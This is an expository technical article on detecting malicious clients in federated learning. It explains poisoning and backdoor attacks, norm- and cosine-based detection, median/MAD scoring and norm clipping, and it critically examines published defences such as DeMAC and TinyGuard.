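# Detecting malicious clients in federated learning from gradient statistics

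## Federated learning and the problem of malicious clients

In federated learning, many parties train one machine-learning model together while each keeps its own data. A central server holds the shared model. Each participant, or client, trains the model on its own records and sends the server only the resulting change, called an update. Clients may be phones, hospitals or banks. McMahan, Moore and colleagues named the method and introduced its standard algorithm in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). Google uses it for its Gboard keyboard, Apple for Siri, and the bank WeBank for predicting credit risk, according to Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues in *Decoding FL Defenses* (2025).

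Because the data stay with the clients, the server cannot check them for problems such as wrongly labelled photographs. A malicious client, one that tries to damage or manipulate the shared model, can send any numbers it likes as its update, and the server has little other evidence to judge it by. Detection from gradient statistics means trying to identify malicious clients from the size and direction of their updates and how those updates compare with other clients'.

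### One round of federated averaging

For this purpose, a neural network is a list of numbers $w$, called its parameters. The loss measures how badly the model predicts a given set of data. The gradient of the loss is a vector with one entry per parameter. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so training takes small steps in the opposite direction. McMahan and colleagues built federated averaging (FedAvg) from these steps. One round of FedAvg works as follows.

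1. The server picks a random set $S_t$ of clients and sends each of them the current parameters $w_t$.
2. Client $k$, which holds $n_k$ training examples, splits them into small batches. For each batch $b$ it takes one step, $w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla \ell(w; b)$, where $\ell$ is the loss and the learning rate $\eta$ sets the length of the step. It goes through its data $E$ times.
3. The client sends the server its new parameters, $w_{t+1}^k$.
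4. The server averages what it receives, giving each client a weight in proportion to its data:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k$$

Here $n$ is the total number of examples that the selected clients hold. A client may instead send only the difference $u_k = w_{t+1}^k - w_t$, and the server computes $w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n} u_k$. The two versions produce the same model because the weights $\frac{n_k}{n}$ add up to one. *A survey on vulnerability of federated learning* (Xie, Hu and colleagues, 2024) gives both.

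In FedSGD, an older and simpler variant, each client computes a single gradient $g_k$ at $w_t$ and sends it. After one local step, the difference $u_k$ equals $-\eta g_k$, so it carries the same information as the gradient. After several steps, the difference is $-\eta$ times a sum of gradients, each computed at a different point because the client's copy of the model moves towards a better fit to its own data. An honest client may also send a longer update simply because it has more data and therefore takes more steps. With batches of 10 and five passes, a client with 600 examples takes 300 steps, while a client with 60 examples takes 30. Researchers often call both quantities "gradients". About 40 per cent of the 50 defence papers that Khan and colleagues surveyed used FedSGD, and a threshold tuned on single gradients may not work for differences.

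McMahan and colleagues designed the method for clients whose data differ. They write $F_k(w)$ for the average loss on client $k$'s data and $f(w)$ for the average loss on all clients' data. If the examples were assigned to clients at random, the expected value of $F_k$ would equal $f$. This is the independent and identically distributed (IID) case. Otherwise, the data are heterogeneous, or non-IID, and $F_k$ can be an arbitrarily bad approximation of $f$. Data on real phones are non-IID because each phone holds one person's messages and photographs. Honest clients with unusual data then send unusual updates, which is a large part of why malicious clients are hard to detect.

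Researchers working with standard datasets have to create the differences between clients' data themselves. McMahan and colleagues sorted MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, by label, cut it into 200 shards of 300 images and gave each of 100 clients two shards, so that most clients saw only two digits. Many later papers draw each client's mix of classes from a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over proportions, with a parameter that sets how uneven the mixes are. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (Dou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses another common method, which divides the clients into as many groups as there are classes. Each example goes to the group of its own class with probability $q$, and otherwise to one of the other groups. Khan and colleagues found that this group method gives all clients nearly equal amounts of data and makes the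 clients within a group nearly identical, while the Dirichlet method varies both the amount and the classes, as real datasets do. About half of the papers in their survey used IID data.

### How one client moves the average

In a simple example, five clients with equal amounts of data train a model with a single parameter. Four honest clients send the updates 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1. If the fifth is also honest and sends 1.0, the average is 1.0. If it sends −14 instead, the average is (4.0 − 14)/5 = −2.0, and the model moves twice as far as it should have, in the opposite direction. The fifth client can make the average equal any target $t$ by sending $5t - 4.0$.

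Adding more clients only means that the attacker has to send a larger update. *GuardFed* (2025) cites a proof by Blanchard and colleagues that no linear combination of updates can tolerate even one Byzantine client, meaning a client that may send anything. As long as that client's weight is above zero, it can cancel all the other updates. To do this, it needs to know roughly what the others will send, which becomes easy late in training, when the honest updates nearly cancel each other out. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes how an attacker can then replace the whole shared model with its own.

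A malicious client can also manipulate the average through its weight because, as Xie and colleagues point out, it can lie about how many examples it holds. Suppose each of the five clients has 100 examples, but the fifth reports 9,600. Its weight rises from 0.2 to 0.96, and an update of −1.0, no larger in magnitude than an honest one, moves the average to −0.92. A server that measures only the size of the updates would not detect the attack.

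### Kinds of bad update

Poisoning means corrupting the shared model through altered data or updates. In data poisoning, a client tampers with its training examples and then trains as instructed. In model poisoning, it tampers with the update itself, which gives it far more freedom. Either kind can be untargeted, which lowers accuracy overall, or targeted, which changes the model's behaviour only on particular inputs.

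Label flipping is the standard form of data poisoning. *A Survey on Federated Learning Poisoning Attacks and Defenses* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a client that relabels its handwritten 1s as 7s. The client computes its update by normal training, but on false data. A few such clients can damage the model. Xie and colleagues cite an experiment on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures, in which 4 per cent of the clients flipped labels and the model's recall on the attacked class (the share of that class's images it recognised) fell by 10 per cent.

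The simplest model poisoning attacks use basic arithmetic to alter a client's update. A client can multiply its update by −1 so that it increases the model's loss. It can add random noise to the update or replace it with noise. It can also multiply the update by a large factor to gain influence over the average, as in the example with −14. Raj P V and colleagues note that reversed and random updates lie so far from the honest ones that existing defences remove them easily. They are therefore a weak test of a defence, yet about 40 per cent of the papers in the survey by Khan and colleagues relied on simple attacks of this sort, including label flipping.

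Backdoors are a subtler attack, in which the model works normally except on inputs that contain a trigger, such as a small pattern in an image. On those inputs, it gives the answer that the attacker chose. Accuracy on ordinary inputs barely changes, so the server cannot find a backdoor by testing the model on them. Attackers often combine methods, for example by training on images that contain the trigger and then scaling the update. Several malicious clients can also each plant one piece of the trigger, which Raj P V and colleagues rate as harder to detect than one pattern that all of them use. Evaluations have not kept up with such combinations. *SoK* (2025), a benchmark of more than 32 attacks and defences, was a response to the habit of testing defences against data poisoning separately from defences against model poisoning.

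A client can also do harm unintentionally, for example because its sensors are faulty or its labels careless. A server may want to treat such an unreliable client differently from a malicious one, perhaps by giving it less weight or asking its owner to fix the data. *SMTFL* (2025), a scheme for training among participants who do not trust each other, allows for occasional errors caused by poor data or the ordinary fluctuations of training. In *Detect & Score*, Xhemrishi, Graell i Amat and Pejo (2025) created clients of graded quality for their experiments by corrupting labels at random. With 15 clients, they changed each label of client $n$ with probability $n/16$, so the first client had about 6 per cent of its labels altered and the last about 94 per cent. A server would probably struggle to tell the last client from a malicious one by its update alone, because the two differ in intent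 and the statistics measure only how unusual an update is. Free-riders, who send made-up updates to get the finished model without doing the training, fall between the two groups because they deceive on purpose but do damage only as a side effect.

### Detection and robust aggregation

Robust aggregation is one of two broad responses to malicious clients. It replaces the plain average with a rule that a few bad updates cannot move far, and it does not need to identify who sent them. In the example above, the median of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and −14 is 1.0, so the attack fails. The trimmed mean, another common rule, discards the largest and smallest values and averages the rest, which here gives about 0.97. It discards the honest 1.1 along with the −14, but this does not matter for limiting the effect of bad updates. With real models, the server applies either rule to each parameter separately,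 so it may discard a client's value for one parameter and keep it for the next.

Detection sorts clients into honest and malicious. This is harder for the server, because rejecting an update now means labelling the client that sent it as malicious, but the server can also use the result in later rounds. The harm from a mistake depends on what the server does with a flagged client. Dou and colleagues ignore the client's update for that round only. They argue that attackers may be malicious in only some rounds, and that permanent removal would also exclude some honest clients. FLDetector, a well-known detector that compares each client's update with a prediction from its past updates, responds more harshly. According to Khan and colleagues, the server stops training when it finds a malicious client, removes that client and starts again.

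Most detectors assume that the server is honest, receives each client's update separately, and knows which client sent it. Secure aggregation, which uses cryptography to reveal only sums of updates, prevents the server from seeing individual updates. Most detectors also assume that the server never receives the clients' training data and does not know in advance which attack to expect. Some methods give the server a small dataset for comparison, but Dou and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect that dataset to match the clients' data. Detectors usually assume that most clients are honest, and *FedNIA* (2025) states this as a condition for every round. Without some such assumption, a detector that looks for outliers could flag the honest minority.

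Dou and colleagues assume the attacker can create fake clients or take over real ones and send any update through them. They test the most severe case, in which the attacker also knows every honest client's update and the server's aggregation rule.

How often the same client takes part also affects detection. Khan and colleagues distinguish cross-silo systems, in which up to about a hundred organisations all take part in every round, from cross-device systems, in which the server selects a tiny fraction of thousands or even billions of devices each round. A detector that relies on a client's history, as FLDetector does, has little history to use in a cross-device system.

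### Measuring how well a detector works

A detector can be right in two ways and wrong in two. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025) uses the standard counts: true positives (TP) are malicious clients that the detector flags, false positives (FP) honest clients that it flags, false negatives (FN) malicious clients that it misses, and true negatives (TN) honest clients that it leaves alone. Three ratios follow:

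$$\text{true positive rate} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad \text{false positive rate} = \frac{FP}{FP+TN}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}$$

The true positive rate, also called recall, is the share of malicious clients that the detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of honest clients that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged clients that are malicious. Many papers also report the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only when both are.

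Suppose 20 of 100 clients are malicious, and a detector flags 16 of them together with 8 honest clients. Its true positive rate is 80 per cent, its false positive rate 10 per cent and its precision 16/24, or 67 per cent. With the same true and false positive rates on 1,000 clients, of whom 10 are malicious, the detector catches 8 and wrongly flags 99, so its precision drops to about 7 per cent. Accuracy is not a useful measure here, because a detector that flagged nobody would classify 99 per cent of clients correctly. A precision figure is therefore hard to interpret without the proportion of malicious clients in the test, and in most experiments that proportion is far higher than is likely in a large deployment. Khan and colleagues set it at 20 per cent and Dou and colleagues at 30 per cent.

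Many papers report none of these figures. They give the accuracy of the final model, which is a sensible measure of robust aggregation but a poor measure of detection. Dou and colleagues measured both, including in runs without any attacker. In those runs on MNIST, FLDetector classified only 52 per cent of the clients correctly, wrongly flagging nearly half of them. The final model still reached 96 per cent accuracy, against 98 per cent with a detector that flagged nobody. Handwritten digits are easy to classify, so a model can learn nearly as much from half the clients as from all of them. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of photographs, FLDetector wrongly flagged 35 per cent of the clients, yet its final model was more accurate than that of DeepSight, a detector that flagged nobody (77 per cent against 75).

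In *FIDELIS* (2025), the global model kept its accuracy above 98 per cent with up to 35 per cent of the clients malicious. The component that judges the updates caught 95 to 100 per cent of the malicious ones for most of training, but its F1 score stayed around 70 to 75 per cent. Together, these figures imply a precision of about 55 to 60 per cent, so roughly four in ten of the updates it flagged came from honest clients.

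A shared model can also stay accurate when no malicious client is caught. Khan and colleagues trained a language model on Stack Overflow posts with about 300,000 clients, using a plain average with no detection, and an attack by fewer than 2 per cent of the clients had no effect on accuracy. In *BRFID* (2026), an intrusion-detection system that pools decision trees from its clients, label flipping conspicuously lowered the accuracy of the attacker's own model, from 0.9996 to 0.8433, but the shared model's accuracy held steady and gave no sign of the attack.

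Overall accuracy can also hide the harm from false positives. If a detector keeps excluding a client with rare data, the model may go on failing for that client while average accuracy hardly changes. Only 4 per cent of the papers that Khan and colleagues surveyed checked how well the model worked for individual clients.

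## What the size of an update reveals

In the example with five clients, the malicious update of −14 stands out because it is about 14 times the size of the others. A real update has thousands or millions of entries, so the server first has to reduce it to a single number for its size, called a norm. Three norms are common. For an update $u$ with entries $u_1, \dots, u_d$, they are

$$\lVert u\rVert_1 = \sum_{j=1}^{d} |u_j|, \qquad \lVert u\rVert_2 = \sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{d} u_j^2}, \qquad \lVert u\rVert_\infty = \max_j |u_j|$$

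The L1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes, so many tiny changes can make it large. The maximum norm depends only on the largest change. The L2 norm is ordinary length, and it squares the changes, so large ones count for more. Suppose one client changes each of 10,000 parameters by 0.01, and another changes only one parameter, by 1. Both updates have an L2 norm of 1, but their L1 norms are 100 and 1, and their maximum norms are 0.01 and 1. Below, "norm" on its own means the L2 norm.

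### Why some poisoned updates are longer

Scaling is the most obvious cause. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, studied an attacker who wants to replace the shared model $w_t$ with a backdoored model $w^*$. The server will average the attacker's update with the others, so the attacker multiplies it in advance:

$$u = \beta\,(w^* - w_t), \qquad \beta = \frac{\sum_k n_k}{\eta_s n_1}$$

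Here $n_1$ is the attacker's number of examples and $\eta_s$ is the server's learning rate, which multiplies the average. With 30 equally weighted clients and $\eta_s = 1$, as in the experiments, $\beta$ is about 30. In most rounds, 90 per cent of the honest updates had norms below 2. A backdoored model only 0.5 away from the shared one would require an update with a norm of 15.

An update can also be long because the client is teaching the model something it has not yet learned. In a standard classifier, the gradient with respect to the final scores is the predicted probabilities minus the label, which is encoded as 1 for the labelled class and 0 for every other class. Suppose the model gives a handwritten 1 a probability of 0.98 of being a 1 and 0.02 of being a 7. With the true label, the gradient is (−0.02, 0.02), which has length 0.03. If the client labels the image as a 7, the gradient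 is (0.98, −0.98), which has length 1.39, almost 50 times as much. At the start of training, when the model gives both digits a probability of 0.5, either label produces a gradient of length 0.71. False labels therefore lengthen the gradient only after the model has learned the true ones.

Many attacks produce updates with ordinary norms. Multiplying an update by −1 changes none of the three norms. *The Vital Role of Gradient Clipping in Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) tests an attack in which malicious clients send the negative of the honest average, which is never longer than the longest honest update. Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ has a length of about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, so an attacker can choose $\sigma$ to match the length of honest updates.

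Backdoor attackers can limit their norm too. In an attack by Sun and colleagues, the attacker repeatedly pulled the local model back to within $M/\beta$ of the shared one during training, where $\beta$ is the scaling factor, so that the norm of the scaled update never exceeded $M$. Several attackers can also divide the scaling factor among themselves. *Identifying Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Anomaly Detection* (Mi, Sun and colleagues, 2022) concluded that a single norm for the whole update often does not clearly separate backdoored clients from honest ones.

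### Comparing clients within a round

No fixed limit on the norm suits every task. *Differentially Private Learning with Adaptive Clipping* (Andrew, Thakkar and colleagues, 2019) reports typical update norms from 0.22 to 135 across six federated tasks without attackers. The norm depends on the model, the loss function, the amount of data on each device and the clients' learning rate, and the learning rate alone ranged from 0.032 to 320 in these tasks. Even within one task, based on Shakespeare's plays, typical norms ranged from 0.25 to 3.6 during training.

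Gradient norms usually shrink as the model improves. In experiments from *An Adaptive Gradient Clipping and Noise Injection Mechanism* (2026), the median gradient norm fell rapidly over the rounds as the loss decreased. A norm limit that suits round 10 may therefore be far too loose by round 500.

The server can avoid most of these problems by comparing only updates from the same round, since those clients started from the same model and normally use the same learning rate. The clients still hold different amounts of data, so one honest client's update may be several times as large as another's. The server could divide each norm by the number of steps the client took, but it relies on the client to report that number truthfully.

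### The median as a yardstick

To decide which norms are unusually large, the server needs a typical value and a typical spread. The mean and standard deviation are poor choices because malicious updates distort them. Suppose seven honest clients send updates with norms of 1.6, 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 and 2.4. The mean is 2.0 and the standard deviation is 0.24. If two malicious clients then join with norms of 6 and 60, the mean rises to 8.9 and the standard deviation to 18.1. The norm of 60 is now only 2.8 standard deviations above the mean, and the norm of 6 is below the mean, so a server that flags anything beyond three standard deviations would miss both. With nine clients, this rule can never flag anyone, because no value can lie more than $\sqrt{8} \approx 2.83$ standard deviations from the mean.

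The median moves only from 2.0 to 2.1. For the spread, the server can use the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the values from their own median. If $x_k$ is the norm of client $k$'s update, then

$$m = \operatorname{median}_k x_k, \qquad \text{MAD} = \operatorname{median}_k |x_k - m|, \qquad z_k = \frac{x_k - m}{1.4826 \cdot \text{MAD}}$$

The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation when the values follow a normal distribution. In the example, the MAD is 0.3. The norm of 6 scores 8.8 and the norm of 60 scores 130, while no honest client scores above 0.7. The score works as long as most clients in the round are honest.

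*Data-Efficient Unlearning-Based Backdoor Detection in Federated Learning* (2026) applies the same scaling to a different measurement of each client. It uses the standard deviation when the MAD is zero, which happens if more than half of the values are identical. It also sets negative scores to zero, so it never rejects a client at or below the median. Applied to norms, this rule would accept free-riders who send near-zero updates.

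Detectors often combine an update's deviation from the median norm with other evidence. *Adaptive Federated Learning Defences via Trust-Aware Deep Q-Networks* (2025) adds a cosine similarity and the update's effect on accuracy on a small validation set. It lists sign-flipping among the attacks that the norm exposes, but the norm can expose sign-flipping only if the attacker also changes the update's norm.

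### GradScore: the norm of the last layer

In *DeMAC*, Yang, Gu and He built a detector on the idea that a task the model has not yet learned produces large gradients. Their GradScore is the L2 norm of the gradient in the network's last layer after the client's first pass through its data. The last layer computes the class scores, so a false label directly affects its gradient. When they trained a backdoor into an MNIST model with batches of 64 images, the GradScore rose with the number of poisoned images in the batch.

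DeMAC starts looking for malicious clients only once the shared model's accuracy has stabilized. The server tests the model on validation data after each round and waits until accuracy has changed by less than 0.5 percentage points between consecutive rounds for 15 rounds on MNIST, or by less than 2 points for 20 rounds on CIFAR-10. From then on, it ranks clients by GradScore, removes the highest-scoring ones and averages the updates from the rest. Yang and colleagues assume that the server knows how many clients in each round are malicious. This is a generous assumption, and it leaves open how many honest clients the server would remove without that knowledge.

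In the main test, the server picked 10 of 100 clients each round, and an attacker poisoned 30 of every 64 images, then multiplied its update by 30. With moderately heterogeneous data (a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5), the backdoor in the end worked on 0.7 per cent of triggered images on MNIST and 5.1 per cent on CIFAR-10.

With a parameter of 0.1, which gives much more uneven data, the attack succeeded almost every time on both datasets. Delaying the CIFAR-10 attack from round 400 to round 600 cut its success rate to 2.4 per cent. On MNIST, raising the accuracy threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 points cut the success rate from 99.8 to 1.3 per cent. Both changes gave DeMAC time to start before the attack, so the failures probably came from the starting rule rather than GradScore. However, a server operator could hardly know in advance to choose 0.6 over 0.5.

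DeMAC was less effective against attackers who poisoned less data. When four clients each planted a piece of the trigger on CIFAR-10, the backdoor worked 3.5 per cent of the time with 30 poisoned images per batch, but 34 per cent of the time with 10. DeMAC did better against persistent attackers on CIFAR-10, where it was the only one of five defences to keep the backdoor out when 30 per cent of clients were malicious from round 80. All of the defences failed on MNIST when 40 per cent of clients attacked from round 10, while the model was still changing quickly.

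Yang and colleagues also argue that an attacker cannot change its GradScore by scaling its update. Their proof treats the gradient as separate from the update, but the server cannot compute that gradient without the client's data. It must either trust the client to report the gradient or estimate it from the update. If the server estimates it, scaling the update would change the score.

### TinyGuard: a longer list of statistics

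*TinyGuard* (Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues, 2026) describes each update with a feature vector called a fingerprint. For an update $g$ with $d$ entries, the fingerprint contains the following statistics.

| Statistic | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Three norms | $\lVert g\rVert_2,\ \lVert g\rVert_1,\ \lVert g\rVert_\infty$ | Overall size |
| Layer shares | $\lVert g^{(l)}\rVert_2 / \lVert g\rVert_2$ for each layer $l$ | Where in the network the change lies |
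| Mean and variance | $\mu = \frac{1}{d}\sum_j g_j,\quad \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{d}\sum_j (g_j-\mu)^2$ | Centre and spread of the entries |
| Skewness | $\frac{1}{d\sigma^3}\sum_j (g_j-\mu)^3$ | Lopsidedness of the entries |
| Sparsity | Share of entries smaller in size than $10^{-6}$ | How many parameters barely change |
| Concentration | Sum of the $k$ largest entries in size, divided by $\lVert g\rVert_1$ | How far a few parameters dominate |

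The server takes the median of each statistic across clients, which gives a typical fingerprint $\tilde\phi$. It then computes each client's distance from it, $s_i = \lVert \phi_i - \tilde\phi\rVert_2$, and flags client $i$ if

$$s_i > \operatorname{median}(s) + \lambda \cdot \text{MAD}(s)$$

The server averages the updates of the remaining clients. Mahdavi and colleagues write the rule in two stages, first standardising the distances and then computing a threshold from the standardised values. The standardised values always have a median of 0 and a MAD of 1, so the result is the same. They recommend a $\lambda$ between 2 and 3. Because they leave out the factor 1.4826, a $\lambda$ of 2.5 corresponds to only about 1.7 standard deviations. If honest distances followed a normal distribution, the server would flag nearly 5 per cent of honest clients in every round, even without an attack.

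The formula also adds differences in statistics that have very different scales. If an update has 100,000 entries with an average size of 0.001, its L1 norm is 100. An honest client whose update is 10 per cent larger differs by 10 on this statistic, while the layer shares, sparsity and concentration can each differ by at most 1. The distance therefore depends mostly on the L1 norm. Dividing each statistic by its own MAD before computing the distance would fix this.

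Mahdavi and colleagues simulated 50 clients with heterogeneous data, 20 per cent of them malicious. They compared TinyGuard with the trimmed mean, with Krum, which keeps the update closest to its neighbours, and with FoolsGold, which gives less weight to clients whose updates are too similar. The table shows the final model's percentage accuracy on MNIST.

| Attack | TinyGuard | Trimmed mean | FoolsGold | Krum |
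|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 97.7 | 96.3 | 82.4 | 71.8 |
| Sign flipping | 95.3 | 94.9 | 85.4 | 68.6 |
| Scaling by 5 | 96.9 | 96.4 | 80.8 | 93.3 |
| Label flipping | 96.9 | 96.1 | 95.9 | 69.7 |

On Fashion-MNIST, TinyGuard and the trimmed mean again came within a point of each other on average. With vision transformers, a different type of network, the trimmed mean was slightly ahead on average in all three tests. TinyGuard's main advantage is that its computation grows in proportion to the number of clients, whereas Krum compares every pair of clients.

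The direct evidence on detection is harder to interpret. Mahdavi and colleagues report a precision of about 0.80 whether they used 50 or 150 clients and whether $\lambda$ was 2.5 or 10, but a fourfold increase in the threshold should normally change which clients the server flags. The reported figure may not be precision in the usual sense, since 80 per cent of the clients in these tests were honest and a detector that flagged nobody would also have classified 80 per cent of all clients correctly. In these runs, the model's accuracy on MNIST with 50 clients under sign flipping was also only 67.8 per cent, against 95.3 per cent in the main comparison, and it fell to 30.6 per cent with very heterogeneous data.

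Mahdavi and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the fingerprint and adjusts their update to imitate an honest one. As the imitation improved, the update's cosine similarity to the attacker's chosen direction fell from 0.33 to 0.07. They call 0.07 comparable to random noise and conclude that an attack cannot be both hidden and effective. But two random vectors with 100,000 entries typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.003, so the hidden update still pushed the model in the attacker's direction, and it could do so again in every round.

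### Clipping long updates or excluding their senders

The server can also deal with a long update by shortening it to a maximum norm $M$ while keeping its direction. This is called norm clipping:

$$\operatorname{clip}_M(u) = \min\left(1, \frac{M}{\lVert u\rVert_2}\right) u$$

With 30 equally weighted clients, no single client can then shift the average by more than $M/30$. Sun and colleagues point out that an attacker who knows the limit will stay within it, in which case clipping and exclusion protect the model equally well. But the two methods affect honest clients differently. If $M$ is 2, an honest client whose update has a norm of 4 loses half of its influence under clipping and all of it under exclusion.

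Sun and colleagues tested clipping on handwritten digits from 3,383 people, with one attacker among the 30 clients in every round. A limit of 3 stopped the backdoor with almost no loss of accuracy, but a limit of 5 did not. A limit can also be too low. In *RoFL* (2021), a limit of 5 on CIFAR-10 blocked a standard backdoor, while a limit of 1 slowed training because honest clients had to shorten their updates so much.

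A good limit is close to the norm of honest updates, so the median norm is also useful for setting the limit. Andrew and colleagues clipped updates to a running estimate of the median norm. This worked about as well as the best fixed limit on five of their six tasks, even though it shortened half of all updates. They were studying privacy, and their experiments included no attackers.

Allouah and colleagues proved that any fixed limit on update norms breaks the usual guarantee for robust aggregation, which bounds the error by how much the honest clients' updates differ. If all honest clients send the same update with a norm of 10, the error should be zero, but a limit of 2 makes the result only a fifth as long as it should be. Their alternative, adaptive robust clipping, sets the limit from the current round's updates. If $f$ of $n$ clients may be malicious, the server shortens the $k = \lfloor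 2\frac{f}{n}(n-f) \rfloor$ longest updates to the norm of the next longest. With 15 clients and $f = 3$, it shortens the four longest to the norm of the fifth. Since $k$ is never smaller than $f$, at least one of the $k+1$ longest updates is honest, so the limit cannot exceed the longest honest norm.

They applied this clipping before robust aggregation rules such as the trimmed mean. On MNIST with extremely heterogeneous data and one malicious client among 11, clipping raised accuracy under the worst of five attacks from about 15 per cent to more than 85 per cent. It made little difference when the data were only mildly heterogeneous.

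Clipping honest clients' updates can also reduce accuracy. *Understanding Clipping for Federated Learning* (2021) found that honest norms vary more when data are heterogeneous, and that clipping reduces accuracy more when the norms are more spread out. Clipping also leaves malicious clients in the system, where they can send an update at the limit every time the server selects them. *RoFL* found that even with a limit, the backdoor became more effective as the attacker controlled more clients per round. A server can combine detection with clipping. FLAME, as *SABRE-FL* (2025) describes it, first sorts clients into benign and malicious groups, then clips updates and adds noise to weaken any backdoor that remains.

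## What the direction of an update reveals

Multiplying an update by −1 does not change its norm, so a server that measures only size cannot detect even this simple attack. It also has to measure direction. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors $u$ and $v$:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert_2\, \lVert v\rVert_2} = \frac{\sum_j u_j v_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j u_j^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j v_j^2}}$$

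The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Suppose an honest update is (3, 4). If one attacker reverses it and another multiplies it by ten, their updates have cosine similarities of −1 and 1 with the honest update.

| Update | Norm | Cosine with (3, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Honest: (3, 4) | 5 | 1 |
| Reversed: (−3, −4) | 5 | (−9 − 16)/(5 × 5) = −1 |
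| Scaled: (30, 40) | 50 | (90 + 160)/(5 × 50) = 1 |

The server needs both the norm and the cosine, because it can detect only the scaled update from the norm and only the reversed one from the cosine. It has to check separately for an update of all zeros, which has no direction.

### Choosing a reference direction

In this example, the server compares each update with a known honest update. A real server needs a substitute, and the average of the current round's updates is a poor choice. In the earlier example with five clients, the malicious update of −14 moved the average to −2.0. The malicious update therefore has a cosine of 1 with the average, while the four honest updates each have a cosine of −1.

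*Byzantine-robust Federated Learning through Collaborative Malicious Gradient Filtering* (Xu, Huang et al., 2021) suggests using the previous round's global update, which the server already has, as a stand-in for a correct gradient. But if that update contained poison, comparing clients' updates with it favours clients that send the same poison again. A client that takes part in consecutive rounds can also compute this reference by subtracting one global model from the next, and then imitate it.

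A few extreme values cannot move the coordinate-wise median far, but when clients' data differ, the median may not resemble any client's update. For example, if three honest clients send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the median is (0, 0, 0), which has no direction.

In the FLTrust defence, the server computes a reference gradient on a small trusted dataset. It weights each client by the cosine between the client's update and this gradient, and gives clients with negative cosines no weight. Malicious clients cannot alter the trusted data, but Mahdavi and colleagues point out that the method depends on the quality of that data and that the server has to compute a new gradient every round. If the trusted data lack a class that one honest client mostly holds, that client may get little or no weight.

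Finally, the server can compare each client's update with all the others and take the median of the cosines. This works if most clients are honest and their updates are fairly similar. If honest clients have very different data, a few malicious clients who send nearly identical updates may agree with one another more than the honest ones do. The number of comparisons also grows from 1,225 for 50 clients to 499,500 for 1,000. According to *FedGuard* (2025), defences based on similarity and those based on trusted data both become much less effective when data are very heterogeneous or many clients are malicious.

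### Small cosines in high dimensions

A cosine of 0.05 between two updates is strong evidence that they are related when the model has a million parameters, though it would not be in two dimensions. If we rotate the axes so that the first of two random directions in $d$ dimensions lies along the first axis, their cosine is the first coordinate of the second direction. The squares of that direction's $d$ coordinates add up to 1, and all the coordinates have the same distribution, so each square averages $1/d$. The typical size of the cosine is therefore $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.001 for a million parameters, and a cosine of 0.05 is 50 times that. Lee, Cho and Kang (2018) proved the equivalent result for angles in *Directional Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Descent via von Mises-Fisher Distributions*. The angle between two random directions is approximately normal, with a mean of 90 degrees and a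 standard deviation of $180/(\pi\sqrt{d})$ degrees, which is 0.06 degrees for a million parameters.

Honest updates can have small cosines too. Suppose each one is the sum of a shared part of length 1 and an individual part of length $r$ in a random direction. The individual parts are nearly at right angles to each other and to the shared part, so the cosine between two honest updates is about $1/(1+r^2)$. If $r$ is 10, this is 0.01. A server that required a cosine of 0.5 would reject every client, but checking only the sign could still separate an honest update (0.01) from a reversed one (−0.01). Comparing an honest update with the average of 50 others raises the cosine to about 0.06, because the individual parts partly cancel in the average and make it a less noisy reference.

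$1/\sqrt{d}$ usually underestimates the cosines that real updates produce by chance, because some parameters change much more than others. *SoK* describes a backdoor attack, Neurotoxin, that exploits the concentration of most of the L2 norm of honest gradients in a small number of parameters. If 10,000 of a million parameters account for nearly all of the norm, chance cosines are about 0.01 instead of 0.001.

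An attack can also depend on a small minority of the parameters, and the rest may then hide it. In *FL-OA* (2026), a defence in which outside auditors check updates, the cosine clearly separated malicious updates from honest ones when computed over only the most important parameters, but not when computed over all of them.

### A probability distribution for directions

To decide whether a direction is unusual, a server could model how honest directions vary. Dividing an update by its norm leaves a vector $x$ of length 1, a point on a sphere. The von Mises-Fisher distribution is the standard bell-shaped distribution on a sphere. Its density is

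$$f(x) = C_d(\kappa)\, \exp(\kappa\, \mu \cdot x)$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean direction, $\kappa$ is the concentration, and $C_d(\kappa)$ makes the total probability 1. Since $\mu$ and $x$ both have length 1, $\mu \cdot x$ is their cosine similarity. If $\kappa$ is zero, all directions are equally likely. The larger $\kappa$ is, the more tightly the directions cluster around $\mu$.

To fit the distribution to $n$ directions, one averages them. The direction of the average is the estimate of $\mu$, and its length $\bar r$ gives the estimate of the concentration:

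$$\hat\kappa \approx \frac{\bar r\,(d - \bar r^2)}{1 - \bar r^2}$$

If all the directions agree, $\bar r$ is 1, and if they cancel out, it is 0.

Lee and colleagues used this distribution to study ordinary training, without clients or attackers. They computed gradients on 3,000 small batches at various points in training and found that the directions became less concentrated as the model improved. For a network with 1.92 million parameters, $\hat\kappa$ fell to about 71,000, which is only about twice the value for 3,000 random directions in the same number of dimensions (about 35,000). By the formula above, 71,000 corresponds to an average cosine between batches of only about 0.001. Clients who train on many batches before sending an update average out some of this noise, but their directions should also become less informative as training continues.

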